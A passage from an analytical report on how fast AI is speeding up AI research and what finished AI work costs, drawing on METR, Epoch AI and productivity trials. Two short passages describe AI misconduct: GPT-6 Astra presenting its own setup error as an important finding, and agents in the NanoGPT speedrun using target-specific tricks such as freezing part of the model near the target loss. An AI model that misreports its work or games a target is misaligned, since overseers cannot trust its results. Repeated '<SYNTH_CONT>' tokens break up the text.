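However, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think that later points have been worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have brought 17%, which is above the threshold in three of the table's four rows. Over the whole period since early 2025, then, the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but the calculation can't establish how strong it was at the end.

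### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single capability score also hides the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms and the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind, so an AI system could become very good at speeding up training code, and use that skill to speed up the code further, while getting only slightly better at running a sales department.

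Broad capabilities accelerate too only if enough of the gain in software efficiency (A) continues to improve them. Suppose a 1% rise in A increases the flow of discoveries by 1.2%, so that efficiency accelerates. If the same rise also reduces the elasticity of broad capability to A by 0.3%, the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capability doesn't accelerate. The elasticity could fall if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply.

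Limits within research itself may also end an acceleration. AI helps most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes a lot, such as testing a new architecture at full scale. Some of the easy targets leave little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as AI works through the parts of research that suit it, with each spurt slowing when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

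An investor therefore can't predict future revenue from a faster research loop. Narrow gains might still lead to broad ones, for instance if an AI system that optimises benchmarks discovers a much better way of learning from few examples. But on present evidence, Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

### What a research dollar buys from an agent

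METR (2026) tried to measure the return to AI labour without relying on self-reported productivity. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR applied the idea to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the labor cost of these improvements, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 140 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled those estimates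 up to match the interviews. It settled on 16 hours for each 1%, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

That is probably too low, because it leaves out time spent on general thinking and on the published research behind some ideas. The effort needed for a further 1% improvement stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β was close to zero over this range. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas got scarcer, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. METR doubts that this balance would last over a wider range.

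The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each had 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when re-tested. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1%, which put its expenditure horizon at $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%, which put its horizon at $3,300. With $10,000, people would have cut the time by about 4%.

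The contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of the time the agents saved came from changes worth keeping, and described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5, for example, froze part of the model just before it reached the target loss, a trick that has little use beyond reaching that particular target. The horizons depend heavily on the price of human effort. If a person could save 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If the same saving cost $10,000, it would be $14,400.

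The shape of the curves is more robust. The better agents found some savings cheaply and then made little further progress. Running an agent a second time doesn't help if it finds the same savings as the first. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches, and conclude that simply buying more inference compute for research was bringing rapidly diminishing returns.

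The agents' setup made them look more expensive than necessary, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a cheaper setup would not have changed the horizons much, though. The test left out people working with AI, who may do better than either alone. The Decoder points out that it also didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were released after the models METR tested.

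### Choosing experiments and leading research

If agents waste experiments, better judgement about which ones to run would raise the return on both AI labour and chips. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) compared how well Claude and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

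This bears on the question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle, because a researcher who learns as much from half as many experiments is less constrained by a shortage of chips, even if labour and compute are strong complements. If experiments make up 60% of research spending and better choices doubled the value of each one, total effort would rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. We can't tell from a win rate whether the gain is that large, because a slightly better decision counts the same as a much better one.

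Claude may also come to lead whole projects. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data that has Claude leading research at the company by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to full automation by the end of that year.

A share of work doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. If Claude did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be finished only twice as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The share also reflects how the company divides up its work, and a company may give a task to AI because AI does it cheaply, even if this removes no bottleneck.

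### How much faster has Anthropic become?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic looked at the output of the whole research process. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

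The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

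The acceleration surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

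METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. ECI scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. If software had been tripling each year and training compute growing 4.5-fold, doubling the overall pace through software alone would require software to improve 3.4 times as fast as before. At λ = 1, research effort would have to rise by the same factor.

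That is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, so they may have been less mistaken than the critics thought. Or the faster scores may partly reflect something other than research effort, and *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a good case that they do. The doubling in the pace of the best ECI scores in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, after it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

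dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a mixture. METR's data fit well with a jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump alone does not fit, because the unreleased models that METR included kept improving quickly afterwards.

One reason to give weight to METR's judgement is that, unlike its critics, it could see Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

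Even if AI did double the pace, the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. A laboratory that adopts a useful tool speeds up once, and with r × u × c below 1 its pace would decline again if it stopped adding staff and chips. Anthropic is still adding both. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

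## From capability to finished work, and what it costs

A firm that gives a job to an AI system pays for computing, failed attempts and checking. The failed attempts and checking can cost many times as much as the computing, so a model that scores higher or costs less to run doesn't lower the cost of finished work in proportion.

### The cost per accepted task

Suppose that an attempt costs c to run and v to check, and succeeds with probability p. The firm checks each attempt and tries again until one is good enough. If the attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the firm always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

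1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

and each attempt costs c + v, so

cost per accepted task = (c + v) / p

If a model's run costs $2, checking its output costs $15 and half the attempts succeed, each accepted task costs $17/0.5 = $34, compared with $60 for a person to do it. Halving the price of a run lowers the $34 to $32, and even a free model would lower it only to $30. Raising the success rate to 80% instead lowers it to about $21.

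Running the model makes up 12% of the cost of an attempt, so a 1% cut in the run price lowers the cost per accepted task by 0.12%. A 1% rise in the success rate p lowers it by about 1%, whatever c and v are. The firm could pay up to $12.20 per run, six times the current price, for a model that succeeds 80% of the time without raising its cost per accepted task.

A top model is most likely to pay for itself on work that is expensive to check. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. If each check costs $15, a model at that price would cost $41.54 per accepted task even if it never failed, more than the $34 for the cheap model that fails half the time. If checking instead takes $100 of an expert's time, the cheap model costs $204 per accepted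 task and the expensive one, at an 80% success rate, costs $158.

Without the cost of checking, the expected price of one correct answer is c/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) call this the "cost-of-pass". They compare it across all available models and a human expert, and value a new model by how far it lowers the minimum. In the example the cost-of-pass is $4, and halving the run price halves it. The measure suits benchmarks, where a program can compare each answer with a key for almost nothing, but when a person has to read the work, it leaves out checking, which is most of the cost.

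The same division gives the time per success. In simulations described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model completed 72.6% of a set of computer-use tasks at roughly 40 minutes each, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes each. The time per success fell from 114 minutes to 55, mostly because the attempts got shorter.

### Repeated failures and missed errors

Retrying a failed task helps only if the next attempt has a fresh chance of success, and often it doesn't. METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, a first attempt succeeds 50% of the time. But two-thirds of the failures come from tasks it always fails, so a second attempt after a failure succeeds only one time in six.

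At a cost of $17, an attempt at a $60 job is worth making only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. The firm should therefore hand the job to a person after one failure. With H for the person's price, the expected cost is

c + v + (1 − p) × H

which comes to $47 instead of $34.

The time-horizon curve connects these costs to capability. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. For the $60 job, this gives:

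| Model's 50% horizon ÷ length of task | Success rate | Cost with independent retries | Cost with one attempt, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 23% | $73 | $63 |
| ½ | 36% | $48 | $56 |
| 1 | 50% | $34 | $47 |
| 2 | 64% | $26 | $38 |
| 4 | 77% | $22 | $31 |
| 8 | 86% | $20 | $26 |

In the top row, the person is cheaper than the model, but doubling the horizon once makes the model cheaper. With independent retries, the first doubling saves $25 and the last one in the table saves about $2. If retries never help, every doubling saves between $5 and $9. Most of the value of further progress then has to come from longer tasks, as the model becomes cheaper than a person on more of them with each increase in the horizon.

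Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose one bad attempt in ten gets past the checker. At p = 0.5, 55% of attempts now pass, so the cost per accepted task falls to $31 before repairs. But 9% of the accepted work is faulty. If each faulty piece costs $500 to fix, the cost including repairs is $76, well above the person's price, though people make mistakes too. At p = 0.8, only 2.4% of the accepted work is faulty, and the cost including repairs is $33.

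At very high reliability, the firm can also save money by no longer checking the work. If each error costs $500, this becomes worthwhile at a success rate of about 97%. At 99%, each task costs $7 without checking and $17 with it. Going from 97% to 99% saves the firm about $10 per task, or $5 per percentage point, compared with about $1 per point between 80% and 97%. A developer's return on making a model more reliable can therefore rise just when the model's benchmark scores have almost stopped improving.

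### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

Changes in c are easier to track than changes in p or v because sellers publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplies archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of running the whole test. That price includes long chains of reasoning, which can make a newer model cost more per question even if its price per token is lower.

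They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then regressed the logarithm of the price on the score and the date. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest (5.3 to 25.9). They summarise the decline as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They had only 13 data points for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the interval included the possibility that the price had not fallen.

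Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The yearly decline was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

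Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, initially at a rate of 75-fold a year and two years later at 4.7-fold. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster at higher scores, from 1.7-fold a year for their weakest group of models on GPQA Diamond to 31-fold for their strongest. An investor who expects to sell today's best performance at today's price should therefore assume that the price will fall at the early rate, not the average.

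The typical price for a given capability falls much more slowly than the lowest price. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of what sellers charge for a given capability across all the models on offer. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. Sellers hardly changed the prices of existing models. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

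Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. That doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because the data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Epoch's lowest prices. But together the two studies suggest that a buyer gets the 13-fold fall in price only by repeatedly switching to the cheapest model, and each switch means testing a new model on the buyer's own work.

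Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. This extra spending accounted for part of the progress in scores. Among the models on the study's price frontier, holding the price of a run constant reduced the measured rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond by about half.

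Even the fastest of these declines has a limited effect on work that people must check. A 13-fold fall cuts the run cost in the example from $2 to 15 cents, but the cost per accepted task only from $34 to about $30. The firm might do better to keep spending the $2 and buy more with it, such as longer reasoning that raises p, or a second model that catches bad attempts before a person reads them.

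### Separating hardware, algorithms and competition

A falling price can mean that the work has become cheaper to do or that the seller earns less on it. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two using open-weight models. Because any company can run these models, the researchers assume competition keeps the price close to the cost of the computing. Under that assumption, the yearly fall in open-weight prices comes only from better hardware and algorithms. Hardware improvements cut the cost of a fixed amount of computing by about 30% a year, and dividing out that improvement leaves the part due to algorithms. The extra fall in the price of closed models measures the decline in sellers' margins.

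The table applies this method to their published figures, using the trend for all models on the frontier instead of a separate trend for closed models. The first row is the product of the last three.

| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
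| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |

Algorithms contribute about threefold a year on both benchmarks. "Algorithms" here means whatever the other two factors don't explain, so it includes better data, distillation and more efficient architectures. The figure covers savings in running models, which may differ from savings in training them.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The 90% interval for the open-weight trend on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2 to 9.6, so the data can't determine the effect of competition on that benchmark. The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only frontier ones, the price fell 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. They argue that developers build many models for speed or for other skills, so a model that looks inefficient on one benchmark may not be. That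 is reasonable, but a sample limited to models that improved on their predecessors will tend to show improvement.

Prices also respond to demand. In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) reported in October that several public indexes of token prices had dropped sharply in recent months, and asked whether demand for computing was as strong as investors assumed. A price drop caused by weak demand lowers customers' costs, just as a better algorithm does, but it lowers the seller's return on chips already installed.

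### Tests on real work

To estimate p for a real job, researchers have to give models real work and judge the results as a customer would. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses whole projects from freelance platforms, in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief and the files a professional delivered. According to UNU's *Beyond the hype*, the average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60.

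At the launch in October 2025, a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best system, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of its projects and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8%. Nearly half of the projects failed because the work was poor, and more than a third were incomplete, according to Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find*. Almost one in five had basic technical faults such as corrupt files. The successes included sound effects, logos, simple web tools and written reports.

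At a success rate of 2.5%, an attempt at the average project is worth making only if running and checking it costs less than $16 in total, which is too little to properly check a 29-hour project. At 20%, the limit would be about $127, and some clients might start to try. The systems behind these figures are more than a year old, so the figures are a baseline and don't show what the best agents can do now.

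OpenAI's GDPval uses shorter and better-defined tasks. It covers 44 occupations, almost all knowledge work, in the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Professionals in each occupation supplied at least 30 tasks based on their own work, along with the files needed to do them. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the comparisons.

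Only a month later, the best system in the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. The gap exists partly because GDPval's tasks are much shorter, its files contain most of the background a worker needs, and a product can beat a colleague's version and still need changes before a client would accept it. A win rate on GDPval is therefore not an estimate of p.

Tests like these are expensive to build. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. Their own suite, EconEvals, cost less than $1,000 and can supply questions for all 1,016 occupations in the US Department of Labor's classification. They searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that matched any of 2,087 work activities, and found enough for 143 of them. For the rest, they had a language model play a worker in the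 occupation and write requests.

Another language model then judged whether each answer was better or worse than one from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Of the ten models tested, all released by 2025, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B came first on 35 of the 37 activities with a clear winner, ahead of larger and generally stronger models. This result may reflect the judge's preferences as much as the models' usefulness at work. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has better tasks, since it tests agents that use tools and requires finished products, while EconEvals tests only a chatbot's answers.

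Epoch AI judged models by the standard it applies to its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 of its everyday tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each result against a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

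Some of the mistakes would be hard to notice. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A checker who read only the conclusions would probably have missed the error, so v is higher for research work than the length of the report suggests.

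A model can meet 65% of the requirements on average and still almost never finish the job. Suppose that a job has 20 requirements and the model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% it does so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern explains how a model can improve for years without finishing a job, and then take it over quite suddenly. Epoch has seen this with basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

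*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November round with those two newer models and four others. Again, none met the employee standard. Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding work, so these failures don't show that the same models would fail at a typical office. A rejected result can also still be useful. In the $60 example, after the firm has spent $17 on running and checking, the draft still saves money if a person can repair it for less than $43.

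### What general scores predict

General capability scores are good at ranking models. Wan and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order on most individual work activities as on the average across all activities. A buyer who knows only that one model ranks well above another on the Epoch Capabilities Index can reasonably expect the higher-ranked model to do better at most office tasks.

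The scores are much less useful for judging whether a model is good enough. A manager could not have told from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 that the model would fall short of Epoch's employee standard. Zhu found a related problem in the price index. Dropping six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models so much that the estimated yearly fall in price shrank substantially under two of Zhu's three methods. The cost of finished work depends on the levels of the scores and the distances between them, which researchers know less well than the rankings.

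Average scores also hide how much a model's skill varies between fields. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the overall ranking would have misled a software company choosing a model.

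Wan and colleagues found that their benchmarks for an occupation predicted models' GDPval scores in that occupation more accurately than general benchmarks did. This may be partly because developers focus their tests on mathematics and coding. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that these fields take up about 40% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs.

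Kan and colleagues think GDPval has the opposite fault, because it picks its fields by their share of the economy and many of the tasks in them could never justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. They left out industries such as government and real estate and concentrated on fields where they expect the best models to matter most. Which selection is better depends on the question. A laboratory estimating what its next model could earn should look at work customers would pay a premium for, while an economist estimating the effect on national output needs ordinary work in its true proportions.

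### Private data, proprietary systems and physical steps

Models could not help with some work even if they scored higher. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot for each step of their tasks and estimated the time saved. In 47% of occupations, the models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks. On tasks where they could not, some obstacles were inherent in chatbots, such as being unable to handle physical objects. The main other obstacles were privacy rules, which stop workers from showing the model the relevant records, and proprietary systems that the model can't operate.

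These are estimates by language models about imaginary workers, and they may be too optimistic. For 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings, Anthropic's data showed little use of Claude. Wan and colleagues take this to mean that use lags behind potential, but it could equally mean that the simulations left out difficulties real workers face.

Missing background is one obstacle to turning capability into finished work, even on very short tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examines why AI had not answered a researcher's own emails. The emails were easy to write, but replying to a message about a job required knowing whether the researcher wanted it and when they were free. Following up on a project required knowing what the two correspondents had said in an earlier conversation.

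A worker can supply the background by hand, but the time this takes should be counted as part of the task. If writing an email takes ten minutes, but explaining the situation to a model takes seven and checking its draft takes two, the model saves one minute, even if it is free and never fails. Giving the model access to the calendar and past messages could remove most of those seven minutes without any gain in capability. The return on that investment depends on software integration, security and permission to use data, which are not part of a laboratory's training budget.

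## From finished work to productivity: what experiments show

Most people who use AI at work still do part of the job themselves. Whether a better model is worth paying for depends on how much more these people would produce with it. Most experiments, however, compare workers who have an AI system with workers who have none. This measures the combined effect of all spending on AI up to that point, not the effect of the next improvement.

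### The same tasks with thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with either no AI or one of 13 language models, which differed in release date and training compute. The participants did tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendors' contracts. Most came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening.

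The pay rewarded both speed and quality. A task took about 26 minutes on average and earned $15. Experienced professionals graded the result out of 7. A grade of 5 or more doubled the pay, and a grade of 0 or 1 cancelled it.

Having a model raised base earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9, so total earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 146%. The gains from newer models were much smaller. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, and the p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 15%. Over roughly the same period, the length of task that models could complete alone more than tripled each year by METR's measure.

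Even 8% may be too high. Merali dates each model in months since November 2022 and counts the group without AI as month zero. Unless the regression has a separate term for having any AI, the estimated effect of newer models includes part of the effect of having AI at all.

The gains were weaker on "agentic" tasks, which required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analytical and writing tasks. A year of model progress cut the time spent on agentic tasks by 4.8%, compared with 10.7% for the others. Neither agentic figure was reliably different from zero. But participants had only simple chatbots with little access to tools, and an agent that operates the software itself might save much more time.

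Merali also graded the models' own answers to the analytical tasks. A tenfold increase in training compute raised these grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali suggests that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own. A worker who handed in the best model's answer would probably have earned the bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the result.

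### How much of the gain came from compute

Merali attributes 56% of the fall in task time to more training compute and 44% to better algorithms. The split comes from two separate regressions. In the first, the logarithm of task time falls by 0.083 for each year of release date. In the second, it falls by 0.0608 for each tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, so

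compute: log₁₀(6.1) × 0.0608 = 0.048

algorithms: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

These rounded figures give 58% and 42%, which Merali uses elsewhere in the paper. They also imply that doubling training compute cuts task time by about 2%, an elasticity of −0.026.

The split between compute and algorithmic progress is little more than a guess. The compute estimate has a p-value of 0.31, so its standard error is about as large as the estimate, and the 95% interval for compute's share runs from below zero to above 100%. The compute estimate also includes some of the effect of better algorithms, as in the regression of ECI scores on training compute. Algorithmic progress is the remainder, so it includes any improvement in how people use the models.

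### From 8% a year to a 20% national gain

Merali then estimates that better models could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of their cost (57%) and by the effect of AI on each task. For this effect, Merali starts with the 81% gain from having any AI and adds five years of 8% cuts in task time, to represent the average over the decade:

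1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.751, a rise of 175%

0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 20%

The weak point is the 175%, because the formula uses the share of labour cost that AI saves, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% gives a national gain of 7.2%, of which about 5.1 percentage points come from having AI at all and only 2.1 from five years of better models. Ten years of progress would raise the total to only 8.6%, because each further cut applies to a task that already takes little time.

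The gain would be larger if firms bought more of the work that became cheaper. For example, it would be about 12% if each kind of task kept its share of total spending. Merali assumes that AI pays for itself on all of the exposed tasks, and the gain would be smaller if it did not on some of them. The calculation also applies results from 26-minute tasks to jobs that often involve projects lasting days or weeks.

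### Timing developers with and without AI

Trials in which developers do their own work avoid artificial tasks. METR (2025) ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

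That result comes from models that are now several generations old. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers returned, and they took 18% less time on tasks with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, the returning developers' time with AI, relative to their time without it, fell by 31% in less than a year, several times Merali's yearly rate. But the intervals are wide, and the developers had also gained more practice with the tools.

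The second trial probably understates the gain. As METR (2026) explains, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so the recorded hours no longer measured their effort. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

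### Why people report larger gains than the clock shows

METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but reported a smaller gain in the value of their work. For March 2025, the median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value, although the trial from that period found a slowdown. The trial involved different people, which might explain the difference, but there are other reasons to doubt the survey responses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

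Part of the gap exists because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose an analyst writes 40 reports in a 40-hour week and makes no dashboards, because each would take ten hours. AI cuts the time for a dashboard to one hour but doesn't help with reports, and she switches to 20 of each. That work would have taken 220 hours without AI, so she can honestly report a 5.5-fold speed-up, but a trial that timed her on her old task would find no gain.

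The gain in value lies somewhere in between. Before AI, she judged a dashboard to be worth less than ten reports, or she would have made some. Now she judges it to be worth at least one. If it is worth one and a half, her week produces the value of 50 reports instead of 40, a gain of 25%. METR (2026) states the general rule, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

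People also misjudge how AI affects their time, which adds to the gap. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated the effect by about 40 percentage points. They chose each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so a change of tasks cannot explain the error.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records don't rely on memory or on volunteers staying in a study, but they measure only activity. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a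 month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Output rose by about 12% at first and reached 1.46 times its earlier level as developers used AI more. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automated reviewers, so they put its total effect at between about 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier output. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% to 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

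The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Each additional pull request therefore cost roughly $45, compared with an average of about $19 for all pull requests in April. The marginal cost would be higher if AI caused only part of the increase. The $45 estimate also excludes other tools and the time people spent on reviews.

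### Better models or more practice

Three new Claude models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data. Developers who used AI did not clearly pull ahead of those who did not after each release, though they should have if better models raise output. However, only 36 developers still worked without AI by the last release, too few for a precise comparison, and the comparison would miss any benefit that reached everyone at once.

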